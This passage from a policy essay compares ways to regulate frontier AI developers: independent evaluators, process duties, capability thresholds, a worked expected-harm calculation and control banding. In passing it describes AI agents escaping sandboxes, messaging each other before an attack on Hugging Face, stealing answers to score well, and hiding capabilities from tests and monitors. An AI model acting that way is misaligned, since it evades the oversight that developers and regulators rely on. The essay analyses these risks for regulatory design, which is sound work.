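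Employees may also feel pressure to limit what they tell outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three staff for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

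The field is also very small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and another co-author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise and do not show that anyone's judgement was corrupt, but they mean that an evaluator may one day want a job from the people she is evaluating.

California's November report proposes that the state license verifiers, and it could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning verifiers to evaluations itself, so that developers could no longer choose their own. Developers would still pay the fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service.

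There is good evidence from another industry for assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors typically reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid the auditors from a central pool, rechecked a sample of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. Auditors in the new system gave far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

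The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that assignment alone would have been enough. The rechecks also relied on a measurement that a second inspector could repeat at the same chimney. Honest evaluators may disagree about whether an AI developer's safety case is convincing, which makes it harder to catch a dishonest evaluator. California could still have a second team repeat some of the work, such as an attack on a developer's filters.

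Assigning auditors to developers also requires a pool of auditors to choose from. If only three organisations can evaluate a frontier model, each will evaluate the same few developers repeatedly. The work is also getting more expensive. One evaluator told Axios that testing a model responsibly on unknown software flaws would mean buying information about them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

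### The power to stop

None of these checkers could have ordered OpenAI to end its test on 27 June 2026. An evaluator inside the company might have learned about the agents' message board and warned its leaders. An Illinois auditor might have described the decision months later in an annual report.

California's November proposal would come closest to the offshore system. Verifiers would test models during training and before release, according to the Governor's announcement, but a judge or the state would decide whether to stop the developer. This would protect companies from a mistaken or overcautious verifier, but a court may take weeks to act, and AI agents can escape in hours.

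OpenAI's September position on training runs leads to the same problem. If a developer had to write a safety case before continuing a run, the decision to continue would still be its own unless somebody else could reject the safety case. A regulator with that power would need enough experts to review the case quickly, because a model keeps changing during training and last month's evidence may no longer apply. HSE reviews platforms whose designs change slowly, but the reviewer of a training run would have to decide several times a year, possibly at great expense to the developer, whether the latest safety case was still good enough.

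## When can a process duty stand in for a threshold?

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses US food safety rules and similar ones to work out when a government should regulate how a company manages a hazard. American meat inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not detect bacteria, and a laboratory test can take so long that perishable meat has to leave the plant before the result arrives. In the late 1990s the US government therefore began to require meat and fish processors to identify the points in their production where contamination could occur, set a limit for each point and keep to it.

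### Coglianese and Lazer's conditions

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish three kinds of rule. A *technology-based* rule prescribes equipment or a method, such as a guard on every saw. A *performance-based* rule prescribes a result, such as an exposure limit. A *management-based* rule, their term for a process duty, requires the company to analyse the hazard and plan its own controls.

If a government could research, monitor and enforce at no cost, any of the three would work. In practice the choice depends on what the government can find out cheaply. It can prescribe a technology if companies operate in similar ways and their methods are stable, because one solution will then suit them all. It can prescribe a result if it can measure that result, or something that closely tracks it. The case for a process duty is strongest when it can do neither:

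| | Companies are alike and methods are stable | Companies differ or methods change |
|---|---|---|
| Results are easy to measure | Prescribe a technology or a result | Prescribe a result |
| Results are hard to measure | Prescribe a technology | Require a safety programme |

In the bottom right-hand case, companies know much more about their own hazards than the government does, and a process duty makes them use that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer give strain injuries as an example. Congress had repealed the ergonomics rule for these injuries two years before they wrote. They add that different kinds of rules may suit different parts of the same problem.

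### Do frontier developers meet the conditions?

The results that matter most in frontier AI are hard to measure. Catastrophes are too rare to count, and test scores depend heavily on the test's setup. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act relies on indirect measures for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and robustness, and that many such measures record what an agent produced but not how. An agent could therefore score very well by stealing the right answer.

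A regulator could count some results, such as how often agents escape from their sandboxes. But it would mostly have to rely on the developer to detect and report the escapes, so a limit on their number would favour developers that don't look for them.

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules or uniform tests, so governments should require continuous risk management instead. Their examples include self-driving cars, social media and hiring software, which can cause very different kinds of harm. It is less clear that frontier developers differ enough to rule out a standard technology.

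This argument is convincing for AI as a whole but less so for frontier developers, a handful of companies that build similar models in similar data centres. Process Safety Management, by comparison, covered more than 25,000 sites when Coglianese and Lazer wrote. The better reason not to require a standard technology for frontier AI is that methods change fast, as they did when developers turned to reasoning after training.

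A process duty therefore suits most of the problem, but a technology-based rule could work wherever developers all do the same thing and good practice is known. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who held workshops on regulating frontier AI in 2023, thought that protecting models against theft was the safety practice closest to being ready for regulation, because standards from other kinds of software already applied. Since the Hugging Face attack, isolating cyberattack tests from the internet looks like another candidate. Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules of this kind. They suggest, for example, that a chatbot could be required to answer a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line.

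*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) draws a different conclusion from the variety of AI, which is that governments should regulate applications rather than general-purpose models. It argues that these models have no common purpose, so rules for them will be broad but shallow. Regulating applications may work for hiring software. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not part of any application, so only a duty on the developer, like those Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would have covered them.

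### The company's interests and the regulator's expertise

A process duty may not work even where it is the best available option. According to Coglianese and Lazer, its success depends largely on how far a company's interests overlap with the public's. Massachusetts requires plants that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to carry out their plans. About 80% of the plants in one survey carried out at least some of their planned projects anyway, presumably because many of the projects saved money.

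If a safeguard costs a company more than the company gains from it, the government has to make the company carry out its plan as well as write one. But that can discourage companies from looking for hazards. Suppose a company thinks planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 to the company on average, and it will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning reveals a safeguard that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million on it. The company then loses $100,000 on average by planning, even before it pays for the planning, so it would rather not plan.

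Frontier developers have their own reasons to prevent some harms, because customers don't want agents that cheat and an attack can lead to a lawsuit. But delaying a model while rivals release theirs is expensive, which tempts developers to skip safeguards. California's SB 53 doesn't remove this temptation, because a developer can avoid an expensive safeguard by leaving it out of its framework.

Under a process duty, somebody has to judge the plans, which American food regulators found hard. The Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44 of them. In 42 cases the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could generally judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Salmonella still became less common in the meat the department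 tested, though the plants' safety programmes may not have been the only cause.

An AI regulator would supervise very few companies, so it could read every plan before approving it. Canada's regulator did this for fish processors, but its American counterpart lacked the staff. The AI regulator would still need experts, who are scarce, and would need to hear about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. It adds that OpenAI has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks unclear reporting duties may be part of the reason.

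Coglianese and Lazer concede that when a government cannot set a standard for results, it may also struggle to say what good management is. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash doubt that the benefits of these strategies are large or reliable enough to make them the main form of environmental protection. Their doubt matters for AI too, but environmental regulators have a better alternative than AI regulators do, because they can measure many pollutants directly.

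### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Legislators also have to decide how specific a duty should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts broad principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a requirement to test models by a set protocol. A process duty can be close to a principle ("assess the risks of your models") or it can be a rule ("run these tests before each release").

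Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, make sure that regulators and outside experts closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build their own expertise. The requirements should then probably become more specific. A specific rule is easier to enforce, but it can go out of date or encourage box-ticking, and it is useful only if the regulator knows what behaviour would reduce the risk. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators can judge a company's practices before they know enough to write detailed rules. This is plausible, because a reviewer who doesn't know how every developer should design its alarms can still see that an alarm goes to someone with no authority to act.

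They also assume that developers' interests differ from the public's. By their own criteria, that difference calls for either specific rules or close oversight, and they choose oversight. Their plan therefore fails if a legislature adopts the principles but never funds the oversight.

Several proposals would turn developers' existing practices into requirements. In 2023 Toner and Fist suggested that developers first report which tests they run, and that governments could make these tests mandatory over time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's framework. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes basing them on the industry's best practice and revising them in cycles. This is practical, but the standard will be weak wherever even the best developers do badly.

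Requirements can become less specific over time. Starting in the 1990s, American nuclear regulators moved from detailed rules towards principles, because the rules had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island and were considered too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues note an important difference from AI: the nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry, because the US military had developed the technology.

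### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with invented figures can show when a safety programme would do better than a capability threshold. Suppose a new model is dangerous with probability p = 0.1, and a dangerous model would cause H = 100 units of harm if nobody controlled it. The expected harm per model is then p × H, or 10 units.

With a threshold, the developer tests every model. The test catches a dangerous model with probability s = 0.8, and the developer then applies strong controls that cut the harm by a fraction c = 0.9. The expected harm is:

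p × H × (1 − c × s) = 10 × (1 − 0.72) = 2.8

With a safety programme, the developer applies the same general precautions to every model and doesn't use the test. If these cut the harm by e = 0.6, the expected harm is:

p × H × (1 − e) = 10 × 0.4 = 4.0

The developer could also run the programme all the time and add the strong controls when the test is positive. Of every ten dangerous models, eight would get the strong controls, which leave 10% of the harm in total. The other two would have only the programme, which leaves 40%:

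10 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 1.6

The programme alone is as good as the threshold alone when the two leave the same amount of harm, which happens at:

e = c × s

With these figures, the programme would have to cut harm by 0.72 to match the threshold. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, 0.45 would be enough:

| Approach | Expected harm if s = 0.8 | Expected harm if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
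| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Threshold only | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Programme only | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Both | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The break-even formula doesn't include p or H, so a regulator can compare the two approaches without knowing how likely a model is to be dangerous or how much harm it would do. Nobody knows either of these for frontier AI. But the regulator still needs e, c and s, and nobody has reliable figures for those.

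The value of 0.6 for e may be far too high. One of the more favourable studies of workplace safety programmes estimated that they cut ordinary injuries by 20%, and there is no comparable figure for disasters. If e were 0.2, a programme alone would leave 8 units of harm, more than a threshold with the poor test. Adding the programme to a threshold with the better test would still reduce the harm slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4. A programme needs to be very effective to replace a threshold, but a less effective one can still be a useful addition.

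### What the model leaves out

This calculation leaves out the cost of the programme, which the developer has to run on every model, including the nine in ten that are harmless. With the original figures, adding the programme to the threshold prevents 1.2 units of harm per model, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. The probability that a model is dangerous matters again once cost is included, because if it were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the programme would prevent only 0.12 units per model.

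The mathematical model also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless AI models. If 10 out of 100 AI models are dangerous, the test would flag 8 of those and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so more than half of the AI models under strong controls would not need them. This may be acceptable if the controls only filter a few kinds of request, but not if they stop the developer from releasing the AI model.

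The most serious omission is the possibility that the test and the programme fail together. Once a developer has a test, the programme reduces harm only from the dangerous models that the test misses. If whatever defeats the test also defeats the programme, the expected harm returns to 2.8, as if there were no programme. If the programme works half as well as usual on those models, the expected harm is 2.2.

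A capability test and the developer's safeguards are quite likely to fail together. A model that hides an ability during a test might also hide it from the developer's monitors, and one overworked team may be responsible for both. A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring safeguards that fail for different reasons. For example, a sandbox with no physical connection to the internet works whether or not the test was right about the model.

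### Control banding

Employers use far more chemicals than regulators have set exposure limits for. *Control banding* lets an employer choose precautions for a substance without a limit by placing it in a broad category of hazard. Britain's HSE introduced a version for small firms, called COSHH Essentials, in 1999. The employer answers three questions:

- How dangerous is the substance, according to the warnings on its label?
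- Does the job use grams, kilograms or tonnes of it?
- How easily does it get into the air?

The answers lead to one of four recommendations: ordinary ventilation, extraction of the dust or vapour at its source, enclosure of the process, or expert advice. The employer does not have to calculate a safe dose.

The categories are deliberately rough. In a similar method that NIOSH published in 2019, the boundaries between bands differ by a factor of ten. For dusts, the bands run from more than 10 milligrams per cubic metre of air for the least harmful substances to 0.01 or less for the most harmful. An employer can therefore choose sensible precautions even if it knows a substance's toxicity only to within about a factor of ten.

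Many nanomaterials, which are substances made of extremely small particles, have properties that are still unknown. A banding tool from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory scores each material on a list of properties and uses the scores to set precautions. An unknown property gets 75% of the points that the worst possible answer would get. Missing information therefore leads to stricter precautions, but not always the strictest.

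An AI regulator could group models into bands by their broad abilities, who can use them and whether they can act on outside computers. A weak model that only employees can use might need only logging. A model that is good at hacking and can run its own code might need an isolated network, a second team to watch it and an outside review. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels already work somewhat like these bands, although they depend mainly on capability.

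Banding is better supported for chemicals, because toxicologists have studied many similar substances and engineers know how well an enclosure works. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI safeguards, and an AI system, unlike a solvent, may try to get around its controls. A banding scheme for AI would therefore need regular revision as incidents show which controls fail.

### When a test gives no clear answer

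Regulators could require developers to treat a capability threshold as crossed when tests don't settle whether it has been, as Anthropic chose to do with Claude Opus 4. A legal duty would require companies to do this even when it was inconvenient.

The law would have to define "unresolved". It could call a test unresolved if the plausible range of results includes the threshold. METR's range for how much Anthropic's progress had sped up included the company's threshold, so under this definition, the threshold would have counted as crossed before Anthropic disclosed meeting it.

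The earlier model gives an idea of when the rule is worthwhile. Suppose that, of the 20% of dangerous models the test does not catch, three-quarters give an unresolved result and the rest pass, and that 20% of harmless models also give an unresolved result. If the developer treats every model with an unresolved result as dangerous, it applies the strong controls to 95% of dangerous models instead of 80%. With the programme also running, the expected harm falls from 1.6 to 1.15.

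For every 100 models, the rule would apply strong controls to an additional 1.5 dangerous models on average, but also to 18 harmless ones. This would prevent 45 units of harm, so the rule is worthwhile if the controls cost less than about 2.3 units for each of these 19.5 models. The rule makes sense if an unclear result leads to better monitoring or security, but it is much harder to justify if every unclear result requires a company to stop work, even though the danger may be the same.

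At present, an inconclusive test result lets a developer claim that its model has not crossed a threshold. If inconclusive results led to stronger controls, the developer would have a reason to improve its tests. It would also have a reason to test half-heartedly and report a clear pass, so the law should require evidence that the test would have found the capability if the model had it. The developer could show that its testers can find the same capability in another model known to have it.

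If tests became so poor that the results for almost every model were unresolved, the threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones, and every covered developer would have to apply the strong controls all the time. That might be the right policy, but legislators should choose it openly rather than arrive at it because the tests stopped working.

### Hard limits or process duties

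A hard legal limit is most valuable when companies are competing. A developer that has to decide whether its safeguards are "adequate" knows that a rival may release a model first, and the vague wording makes it easier to favour speed. A hard limit would bind the rival too, if the government could enforce it against every serious competitor.

Limits are also easier to enforce, since taking a noise reading is much simpler than gathering the evidence OSHA needed against Pepperidge Farm. A clear limit helps employees, who can refuse an order to exceed it without having to prove that the order is dangerous.

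A numerical threshold that is easy to enforce can also be easy to avoid. Toner and Fist give the example of American banks, which must report transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large payments into smaller ones. A limit on capability would be hard to enforce anyway, because competent testers can disagree about how capable a model is.

Regulators can get many of the advantages of a hard limit without measuring capability. They could ban developers from connecting cyberattack tests to the internet, or require them to stop a test if the model escapes. An inspector could check compliance with either rule fairly easily. But these rules would not restrict how capable a model may become, so they would not satisfy people who think some models are too dangerous to build.

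The main advantage of a process duty is that it can cover hazards nobody thought to list. A test for knowledge of biological weapons cannot detect a different kind of danger. If a fraction q of the expected harm comes from hazards that the tests don't cover, the programme matches the threshold at:

e = c × s × (1 − q)

If q is a quarter, this falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The programme in the example, with e = 0.6, would then do better than the threshold, leaving 4.0 units of harm instead of 4.6.

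This optimistically assumes that the programme works as well on unlisted hazards as on listed ones. No capability threshold mentioned messages between agents. OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' messages to each other but did not investigate them in time to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

A process duty needs to explicitly require the developer to investigate unexpected behaviour, and to specify who must do it and how soon. Even then, an inspector who finds no reports of unexpected behaviour can't easily tell whether nothing happened or nobody looked. One way to find out would be to plant a harmless anomaly in the developer's logs and see whether anyone reports it.
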